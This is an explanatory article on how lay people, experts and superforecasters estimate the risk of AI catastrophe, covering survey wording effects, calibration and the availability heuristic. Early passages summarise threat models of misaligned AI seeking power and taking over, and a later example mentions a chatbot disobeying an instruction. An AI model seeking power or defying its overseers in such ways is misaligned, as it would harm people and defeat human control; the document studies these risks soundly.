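# How lay people judge the risk of an AI catastrophe: availability, extraordinary claims and calibration

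## What is being judged, and what a probability means here

Lay judgements of AI risk are ordinary people's estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to do humanity grave harm. Ordinary people here are those who neither work on AI nor have a tested record as forecasters. Pollsters and researchers now regularly ask them for such estimates, including, at the most extreme, how likely AI is to kill a large share of the people alive. AI has never caused a disaster on anything like that scale, so people have no instance to remember and no total to look up. Someone judging the risk of a house fire, by comparison, may remember one or can look up how many the fire service attended last year. People therefore base their estimates of AI risk on other material, mostly arguments they have met at second hand.

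Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sets out the two main lines of those arguments: people turn very capable AI into a weapon, for instance to create a pathogen or cripple infrastructure, or people lose control of the AI itself. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the loss-of-control argument into a chain of premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. Hadshar lists four of them in an account of forecasters' views on AI risk. Carlsmith put 65% on it becoming possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and 80% on there being strong incentives to build and deploy them. He put 40% on it being much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. He put 65% on some deployed systems then seeking power on a large scale, doing perhaps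 more than a trillion dollars of damage. The four figures multiply to about 14%, his estimate for events of that size by 2070. Further premises, about whether the damage grows until humanity loses control for good, bring his figure down to 5%.

### Which outcome, and by when

People who work on AI often speak of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. According to Axios, some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of doom at 10–20%. The two men may be estimating different outcomes, even though their ranges are similar.

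Careful surveys define the outcome in advance. The mildest outcome in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is an AI harm event, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The crash of a single airliner would qualify if AI caused it. In a catastrophe, more than one in ten of the people alive at the start die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Extinction is the end of humanity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest that the same institute ran in 2022, it meant a human population below 5,000.

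Other researchers use the same words for harms of different sizes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" harm starts at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and it also covers intangible losses such as the collapse of democratic norms. The institute's death threshold is about 800 times higher, so percentages from the two studies refer to different events.

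Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over their future, need not involve mass death. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers a case where misaligned AIs, meaning systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. The author's admittedly rough guess is that, if this happened, about half of the people then living would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. Somebody who accepts these figures and gives takeover a 10% chance has to put extinction by that route at 2.5%, which leaves 7.5% for futures where some people live on without power. That person could honestly give either 10% or 2.5% as "the risk from AI". Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, worked from historical comparisons and reached the same ordering, with the expected degree of AI control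 over the world far above the odds of extinction.

The three outcomes with death tolls or damage thresholds are nested, since every extinction by AI is also a catastrophe and every AI catastrophe is also a harm event. A person can therefore say 60% for a harm event, 5% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction without contradiction. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up, her answers imply 55% for a harm event that stays short of catastrophe, 4% for a catastrophe that humanity survives, 1% for extinction and 40% for none of these. She would be wrong to rate an outcome as more likely than a broader one that includes it, such as extinction as more likely than catastrophe, whatever the facts about AI turn out to be.

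Real answers vary just as widely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of an AI harm event by 2050 at 62%. The median for an AI catastrophe by the same year was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

The date matters as much as the outcome. Hadshar reports the following medians from the XPT's superforecasters, people whom the organisers recruited for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests:

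| Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about six times their figure for extinction by that date, and about two hundred times their figure for a catastrophe by 2030. The AI experts in the tournament gave higher figures throughout, but theirs also rose with later dates. Even the ranking of dangers depends on the outcome. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%).

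Estimates differed even more when both the outcome and the date changed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it work through their disagreement for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic finished with a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30%. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 40%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report that the two groups were far apart on this century or that they were fairly close on the next thousand years.

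### Probability as a degree of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three meanings of "probability". It can be a physical feature of a system, like the chance that a radium atom decays within a year. It can be the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim. Or it can be a person's degree of confidence, as when somebody says it will probably rain this week. Surveys about AI catastrophe collect degrees of confidence. There is no record of how often civilisations survive building advanced AI, so a respondent who says 2% is reporting how strongly she expects a catastrophe. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "just giving you their gut feeling", which presumably applies to his own estimate of 10–20%.

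Even a gut feeling can be expressed as a probability. Imagine a bag of 100 marbles, two of them red. If a person finds an AI catastrophe by 2100 exactly as likely as drawing a red marble blind, her degree of belief is 2%. If she would find the red marble more surprising, it is higher. Philosophers have often used bets for the same purpose, since the odds at which someone will bet are a clue to what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* observes that this method breaks down for events that nobody could verify. Human extinction is an extreme case because the winner could never collect, so researchers have to rely on what people tell them.

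The rules of probability constrain those answers only loosely. Under them, a person can't consistently rate extinction as more likely than catastrophe, but they don't determine where she should start. A sceptic at 0.12% and a worried expert at 20% can both be consistent. Judging which of them is nearer the truth requires evidence about the world, or at least about who tends to be right.

A degree of belief also differs from worry. Many of the sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied found their own forecasts worryingly high, although those forecasts were a small fraction of the other group's. A one-in-800 chance of losing everyone may reasonably trouble a person more than an even chance of losing a wallet. A poll showing widespread concern about AI therefore does not measure how probable the respondents think a catastrophe is.

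People may also give priority to a risk they think less probable than another. Hadshar reports that when the XPT's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely. They may have thought that AI had received too little money so far. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers.

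Deciding whether to act also involves other considerations, above all what one would have to give up and whether the action would work. People insure their homes against fires they firmly expect not to have. Someone could believe the risk from AI is large and still do nothing because she thinks nothing would help.

### Base rates, evidence and calibration

Where past cases exist, they are the natural place to start. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether tomorrow's 7.40 train will be late. By her tally, it was late on 30 of the last 200 mornings. Those 200 mornings are her reference class, the set of past cases with which she groups the new one. The frequency of late trains within it, 15%, is the base rate. Then she hears that it will snow. Ten of the 200 mornings had snow, and the train was late on six of them, so the base rate for snowy mornings is 60%. Both counts are correct. The snowy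 mornings resemble tomorrow more closely, but there are only ten of them, and there is no formula for weighing similarity against the number of cases.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which reference class to use. The sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, have often died out after humans arrived.

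A base rate is where an estimate begins, and Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move it. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Setting the snow aside, suppose the commuter's phone shows a delay warning. In her experience, a warning appears on 80% of the mornings when the train is late and 20% of the mornings when it is punctual, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Her prior odds of a late train are 30 to 170, or 3 to 17. Multiplying them by 4 gives posterior odds of 12 to 17, a probability of 12/29 or about 41%. She can get the same answer from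 her tally. A warning appeared on 24 of the 30 late mornings and 34 of the 170 punctual ones, so the train was late on 24 of the 58 mornings with a warning, or 41%. The warning nearly triples her estimate, but the train is still more likely than not to be on time. Another traveller who sees the same warning on a line where half the trains run late should go from 50% to 80%.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, about 10% of the days she gives 10%, and so on. It takes a long run of forecasts to show that she is poorly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see rain after a forecast of 10%.

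### Lay people, experts and superforecasters

Much of the evidence on AI risk comes from comparing the answers of three groups. One is lay people, who have neither professional expertise in AI nor a measured record of forecasting. Some samples of lay people are more typical of the public than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes about 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the national population, but weighting cannot correct for their experience as research participants.

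AI experts know the technology or its effects through their work. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and specialists in AI policy, so only some of their experts have trained large models. The researchers traced about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

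Superforecasters earned the name in earlier tournaments by ranking near the top under a scoring rule, a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known. Few of them are AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes their advantage as a record of accuracy over short time horizons, and Hadshar adds that they built it mainly on geopolitical and economic questions. There is little evidence on whether their skill extends to technical fields, to forecasts decades ahead or to events without precedent, and forecasting an AI catastrophe involves all three.

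In the XPT, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from several fields debated such questions for four months, with rewards for persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. A lay person who wants to defer to better-informed people therefore still has to decide which of them to follow.

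## What the public says, and how the question changes the answer

The newest survey comparing the public with specialists only partly supports the premise, common in discussions of AI risk, that ordinary people think a catastrophe unlikely. In the ninth round of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI harm event by the end of 2050. The median member of the public answered 35%, or less likely than not, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster.

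A harm event requires only fifty deaths, though, and the experts and superforecasters mostly expected one to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Some lay respondents may have pictured something much larger, which would have lowered their figure. The experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was only 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's summary of the round gives no public figure for a catastrophe, so the 35% doesn't show how lay people rate the worst outcomes. Earlier surveys did ask the public about extinction, and the typical lay answer was higher than the superforecasters'.

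### Worry and spontaneous mention

Polls that ask about worry make the public look alarmed. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, Politico polled more than 2,000 adults, who rated the likelihood in words instead. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including the 17% of the whole sample who were "almost certain". The risk seemed very small or absent to 22%.

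The timing probably matters. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei had called on American AI companies to slow down together. LEAP's respondents had answered three months earlier. The word "could" also matters, because someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity under some circumstances can agree with the statement without expecting it to happen.

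Far fewer people bring up AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts answers that mention AI, robots or computers, but not those that say only "technology". The share of respondents naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. That survey had only 300 respondents, so the latest figure could be off by about five points either way by chance alone. The group itself calls the method rough because some respondents do not take the questions seriously.

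The counts are low partly because people had to recall an answer. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults an open question of the same kind and estimated that 9% of the population would name AI. A year earlier, 17% of people picked AI when the polling firm YouGov showed them a list of threats. Other dangers did worse on the list. Climate change got 58% in the open question but only 38% from the list, perhaps because people picked about two items from the list but wrote down three of their own. Picking fewer items should have lowered AI's share too, yet its share was nearly twice as high on the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI by themselves but find the danger plausible once somebody raises it, or that they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly.

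A top-three ranking doesn't show how likely people think each cause is. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of extinction this century is 4% from nuclear war, 3% from climate change, 3% from a pandemic and 2% from AI. If a pollster asks her to list three causes, she leaves AI out. If a second asks whether she is concerned that AI could threaten human survival, she says she is somewhat concerned. If a third asks for a number, she writes 2%. Her opinion is the same each time, but the pollsters record her as unaware, worried and fairly sceptical.

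People can regard AI risk as a serious matter for governments and still hardly think about it themselves, so the answer also depends on which kind of concern the pollster asks about. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the same poll, 68% said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" at most.

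People also worry about different AI risks. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone can sincerely fear what a hostile government might do with AI and still give a very low probability that AI will escape human control.

### From words to percentages

Rethink Priorities also provides the best-known example of how changing the question can change the apparent opinion. In April 2023 it asked people to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a scale of words, and an estimated 66% of the population thought it "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in June, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%.

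The switch from words to numbers may not explain the whole difference, because the date in the question changed too. The 66% referred to the next ten years. For the next fifty years, 46% chose "not at all likely", which is the fairer comparison with a question about extinction by 2100. The June poll also asked people to rate the statement about extinction. If they read it before giving a number, it may have made the danger seem more credible.

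Even the fairer comparison suggests that some people would call a danger "not at all likely" and also give it a probability of one in ten. If the two samples held similar views, the 46% who thought extinction "not at all likely" would correspond roughly to the lowest 46% of the percentage answers, and those answers run up to just under 15%. The later end date may explain part of this discrepancy, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

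People use the same probability words for different numbers, depending on what they are describing. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10% and "unlikely" for anything below 33%. By that standard, 15% is unlikely. Many people would call a 15% chance of human extinction enormous, and a respondent to the Politico poll might well have called it "moderate". We therefore cannot convert the answers of Politico's two thirds into a percentage risk, since nobody knows what number each respondent attached to the word.

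Percentages are less exact than they look, especially for small risks. The most common answer to Rethink Priorities' question was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. Most people answer in whole numbers, so 1% is in practice the lowest answer above zero. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 then has to round down to zero or up to 1%, which is a hundred times her estimate. If she picks 1% because she doesn't want to rule out a catastrophe, her answer looks the same as that of someone who has carefully estimated the chance at one in a hundred.

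People also round to familiar numbers such as 5, 10, 20 and 50. Rounding 48% to 50% does little harm, but rounding 2% to 5% multiplies the estimate by two and a half.

In everyday speech "fifty-fifty" often means "I have no idea", and some people write 50% in a survey for that reason, though they might have preferred not to answer. Eileen Yam, a researcher at the Pew Research Center, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "not sure" on questions about AI, the share choosing it can reach the high teens or low twenties. A survey that requires a number counts these people's answers as estimates. Imagine that 80 of 100 respondents write 1% and the other 20, who have no view, write 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is nearly 11%, and almost all of it comes from the people without a view. A mean well above the median, like the 26% that Rethink Priorities reported,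 may come from a minority who are very worried or from people who wrote 50% because they had no view, and readers can't tell which from the two averages alone. Rethink Priorities warned that its mean might mislead and advised others to show how the answers were spread.

Lay people tend to overestimate small percentages, even on subjects where the true figure is known. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reworks data from a YouGov survey in which Americans estimated the size of various groups. About 3% of Americans are atheists and about 3% are gay or lesbian, but the median guesses were 28% and 24%. Guessing the size of a group is a different task from estimating the chance of an event. Still, if people overestimate small probabilities in the same way, a median of 15% for extinction could come from people who think it quite improbable. We can't correct the 15% for this effect, because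 nobody knows the true figure for AI.

Ezra Karger, who led the XPT, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. On a New York Times podcast, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger remembers it, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards the lower side. When pressed on whether she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. She may have meant 15% literally, but someone who just wanted a number that sounded small might give the same answer, because elections and weather forecasts have made numbers in that range familiar.

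Asking people to choose from ranges doesn't remove the difficulty. When an audience at Harvard answered a similar question this way, the median fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who wrote their own numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the use of ranges among several possible reasons for the gap, along with a change in wording and the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

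### The same people, asked in two ways

Different polls have different respondents, which always leaves some doubt about whether the question itself changed the answer. The survey of the public that accompanied the XPT in 2022 largely avoids this problem because its organisers went back to people who had already answered.

They first surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, and asked for percentages. The median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The 2% figure falls between the 0.38% given by the tournament's superforecasters and the 3% given by its AI experts. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he first wondered whether the tournament had produced any information that random people on the internet couldn't have provided.

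In the follow-up, the organisers showed members of the same sample ten events with their probabilities. A tossed coin lands tails 1 time in 2. Over a lifetime, 1 person in 300,000 dies from lightning. One randomly chosen newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. Respondents then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each danger. The medians fell as follows:

| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after ten examples | Size of the fall |
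|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

As a group, respondents first put the chance of extinction from AI at one in fifty. When asked a second question, which contained no argument or news about AI, they put it at a third of the chance that a given baby will grow up to be president. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the danger would reach opposite conclusions from the two estimates.

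The organisers introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Either could plausibly have caused the fall. People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for elections and rain, so the format may affect which answers seem sensible. Respondents may also have learned from the examples how small a probability can be, or simply imitated the very small numbers in them.

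Experiments on more ordinary hazards have varied the answer format and the comparison risks separately. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare dangers. Some answered as "1 in x" and others as "x in 100,000". The two forms are mathematically equivalent, since 5 in 100,000 is 1 in 20,000. In the first study, some participants also saw a risk ladder, a display that lists other risks with their likelihoods. In the other two, some saw a set of comparison risks.

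The answer format strongly affected the size of people's estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparison risks weakened this effect. The comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates for moderately likely and very likely hazards less. But they did not make people's estimates more consistent with the ratings the same people gave on other scales, so there is no sign that the lower estimates expressed their opinions better.

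On this evidence, the form of the answer has the more persistent effect, because providing context did not remove it. But this doesn't show that the form caused most of the fall in the XPT survey. The studies compared "1 in x" with "x in 100,000", neither of which is a percentage. The XPT respondents were also estimating a risk that may lie near the bottom of any scale, where comparison risks have the most effect.

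A further test by the XPT's organisers suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. They asked the public again after removing the lowest probabilities from the list. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained, so their answers depended on where the list ended. Karger thinks these respondents may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or may have chosen the smallest number only to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" means much the same as "not at all likely".

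A known bias in how people judge ratios appears to work in the wrong direction to explain this difference. Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge a rare event less likely when its chance is written with small numbers, such as 1 in 20, than with large ones, such as 10 in 200. If "1 in 50" feels smaller than "2 in 100", a person should need less extreme odds to express the same feeling of improbability, so their answer in the "1 in X" form should be a little higher than their percentage. In the XPT, the "1 in X" answers were lower by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

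The graduates also answered two related questions in other units, according to an account Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If the risk were the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would imply about an 11% chance by 2100. They also predicted that only 9 billion more people would ever be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in the early 2090s.

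So the typical answers imply an extinction risk this century of 5%, about 11% or 1 in 15 million, or an end to human births within a lifetime, depending on the unit used in the question. Few of the graduates can have known how many babies are born each year, and some may have named a year by imagining one particular disaster. The low birth figure is therefore poor evidence of despair, but it suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind and worked out a new answer each time from whatever the question supplied.

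The form of the answer can't account for every gap, however. Rethink Priorities and the XPT's organisers both asked for the percentage chance of extinction by AI by 2100. Rethink Priorities got a median of 15% from a sample representing all American adults, while the XPT's organisers got 2% from a sample of graduates. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys, in November 2022, followed by a great deal of public argument about AI. Either difference, in sample or in timing, might explain a good part of the gap.

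### Reading a single figure

Polls are still useful for tracking change. Repeating the same question in the same words keeps most of the distortions constant, so a change over time is easier to trust than any single result. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 52% by June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The question is about AI in general, so someone worried about her job would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

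YouGov's question is closer to the subject. In April 2023, 46% of 1,000 American adults were concerned about AI causing human extinction, which was more than 80,000 Hours had expected (*The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*). Since then, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The difference between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 does not show a 27-point rise in concern, because the two firms asked different questions. In YouGov's own recent figures, neither liberals nor conservatives come near 73%.

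Comparisons within one survey are also fairly safe. In the XPT follow-up, the graduates' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was two fifths of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. Both estimates were far lower in odds, but the ratio between them changed little. A poll may therefore be a reasonable guide to how people rank AI against other threats, even where its percentages are unreliable.

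Comparisons between groups are less reliable when the probabilities are small. As of Karger's 2024 interview, his team had not yet asked superforecasters or experts the "1 in X" question. People who work with probabilities may be less swayed by a question's format, in which case part of any gap between them and the public comes from the format. The public's 2% and the experts' 3% are close, but the two groups' answers might be far apart in another format.

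In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild found that lay people's intuitions about probability could be highly accurate, depending heavily on how the researchers asked for them. Their subjects had seen relevant data, which the researchers controlled exactly so that they could check the answers. People asked about extinction by AI have no such data, so the wording of the question can influence their answers more.

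The premise that lay people think an AI catastrophe unlikely is therefore best supported by the questions that drew the highest estimates. A figure of 35% is well above the bottom of the percentage scale, in a range where comparison risks changed people's estimates less, and LEAP asked all three groups the same question. It is reasonable to conclude that the public in mid-2026 expected a serious AI accident or attack less confidently than the experts did. The public's median estimate for extinction has ranged from 15% to 1 in 30 million, so different polls could support calling lay people either complacent or panicked.

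## The availability heuristic and what it predicts about AI

A respondent with no settled probability in mind has to construct one, and she can draw on the wording of the question and her own memory. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances or associations come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick and usually adequate answer.

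One of their examples is a person who wants to know the divorce rate in his community. He can't check every marriage, so he thinks through his acquaintances. Several divorced couples come to mind within seconds, and he senses that more would follow if he kept going, so he concludes that divorce is common. He has answered a question about the community with a fact about his own memory, probably without noticing.

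People can quickly and fairly accurately estimate how many examples of something they could recall before trying to recall any. Tversky and Kahneman gave students seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of some other category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers students produced, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is often reasonable to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. But these judgments can be wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, such as fame or recent news coverage.

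### Letters, names and causes of death

A typical English text has about twice as many words with K as the third letter as words with K as the first, but words like "kitchen" come to mind faster than words like "bake". Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. In words of three letters or more, all five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

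In another experiment, the researchers played recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. People asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 people who instead judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. This is better evidence for the heuristic than the experiment with letters, because the researchers measured recall as well as judgement, although in different people.

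The letter result is easy to reproduce. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, put the question to about 2,900 people, who again judged first place more common than third. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a register of replications, puts the effect at half a standard deviation. But availability may not be the cause. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first place than in third, so someone who knew only this general pattern, and nothing about K in particular, would make the same mistake.

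Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested whether people judge how common a letter is in a given position by how many words they can recall. They compared first and second place for 13 letters in German. They first gave 131 students ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in a given place. The typical student did not produce more words with the letter in second place for any of the letters. If people judged by recall, then, they should hardly ever rate a letter as more common in second place. But their judgements generally followed the true proportions, although they overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones.

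Letters are a long way from deaths. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people about 41 causes of death in the United States. In one of their experiments, 74 people recruited through a student newspaper estimated how many Americans each cause killed in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that car accidents killed 50,000 and the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. Their average estimates (geometric means, which limit the pull of extreme answers) included these:

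| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, told about car accidents | Estimate, told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave some causes, such as floods and car accidents, higher estimates than others that were about as common. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that films and news coverage were partly responsible. In 184 issues of a local newspaper, they counted 278 reported deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans.

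The link with the news has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies of the same kind, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, more coverage than their frequency warranted. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the American data. Deaths that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much more consistently. Pachur suggests that people may discount examples they know only from the media.

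He was comparing dramatic causes of death with quiet ones, so the broader finding that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones still holds. But availability may explain little of it. People who guess with a lot of error tend to give answers closer to the middle of the range than the true value is, as Sedlmeier and colleagues' participants did for letters that rarely come first in a word. Botulism causes two deaths a year, so almost any wrong guess will be too high.

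### How easily, or how many?

A person who can easily recall examples usually recalls a lot of them, so the 1973 experiments couldn't show whether people go by the feeling of ease or by the examples themselves. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two by asking some participants to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively and others to recall twelve. Twelve examples are more evidence of assertiveness, but they are harder to find. Participants who had to recall only six rated themselves as more assertive, as if the others had taken their difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. In a further experiment, the researchers gave participants a reason to blame the difficulty on music playing in the room. According to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), those who had recalled twelve examples then rated themselves as more assertive than those who had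 recalled six.

The ease-of-retrieval effect became one of the best-known results in the field, but it has since proved hard to replicate. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that a team repeated twelve psychology experiments on a large national sample and reproduced all of them except this one, which had 1,323 participants. Groncki and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also failed to reproduce it with 661 people. In three of their four experiments, people found the tasks easier or harder as intended, but this had no detectable effect on how confident or assertive they said they were.

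By contrast, *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled results from 142 papers and found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, even after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. Replication Index reanalysed the same data, giving larger studies more weight, and found an effect close to zero. In a newer set of 128 published tests, 83% were statistically significant, but the strength of their results implied that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been, so many failed attempts have presumably gone unpublished.

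The reanalysis doesn't rule out a real effect when people have little stable information to draw on. It contrasts ratings of one's own assertiveness, which people form early and rarely change, with judgements of how expensive a shop is, where three experiments gave strong results. Few people have stable information about human extinction, so ease of recall might affect how they judge the risk from AI. That is a guess, however, and the record of the original experiment gives little reason for confidence in it.

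The looser claim, that people judge by the examples they happen to recall, has better support, both from the famous-names experiment and from Pachur's finding about deaths among people's own acquaintances. For AI, the most important factor is which examples a person can recall.

### Other ways a film might change an estimate

Suppose a woman thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%. She watches a film in which an AI launches nuclear missiles, and the next day she puts the chance at 10%. Availability could explain the change, since the film may come to mind when she considers the question. There are several other explanations, which are easy to confuse with availability.

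She may be judging the risk by how she feels. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. A person who feels dread when she thinks of something rates it as riskier, whether or not she can name a case. If dread is the cause, an equally frightening film about a volcano might have raised her answer too.

Or she may be judging by resemblance. *Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) describes people judging an event more probable the more it resembles the process that would produce it, a shortcut called representativeness. If the woman reads that a chatbot disobeyed an instruction, and the film began with a machine doing the same, the real event may look like the start of the same story. She needs only one case for this, and it doesn't matter how easily she recalled it.

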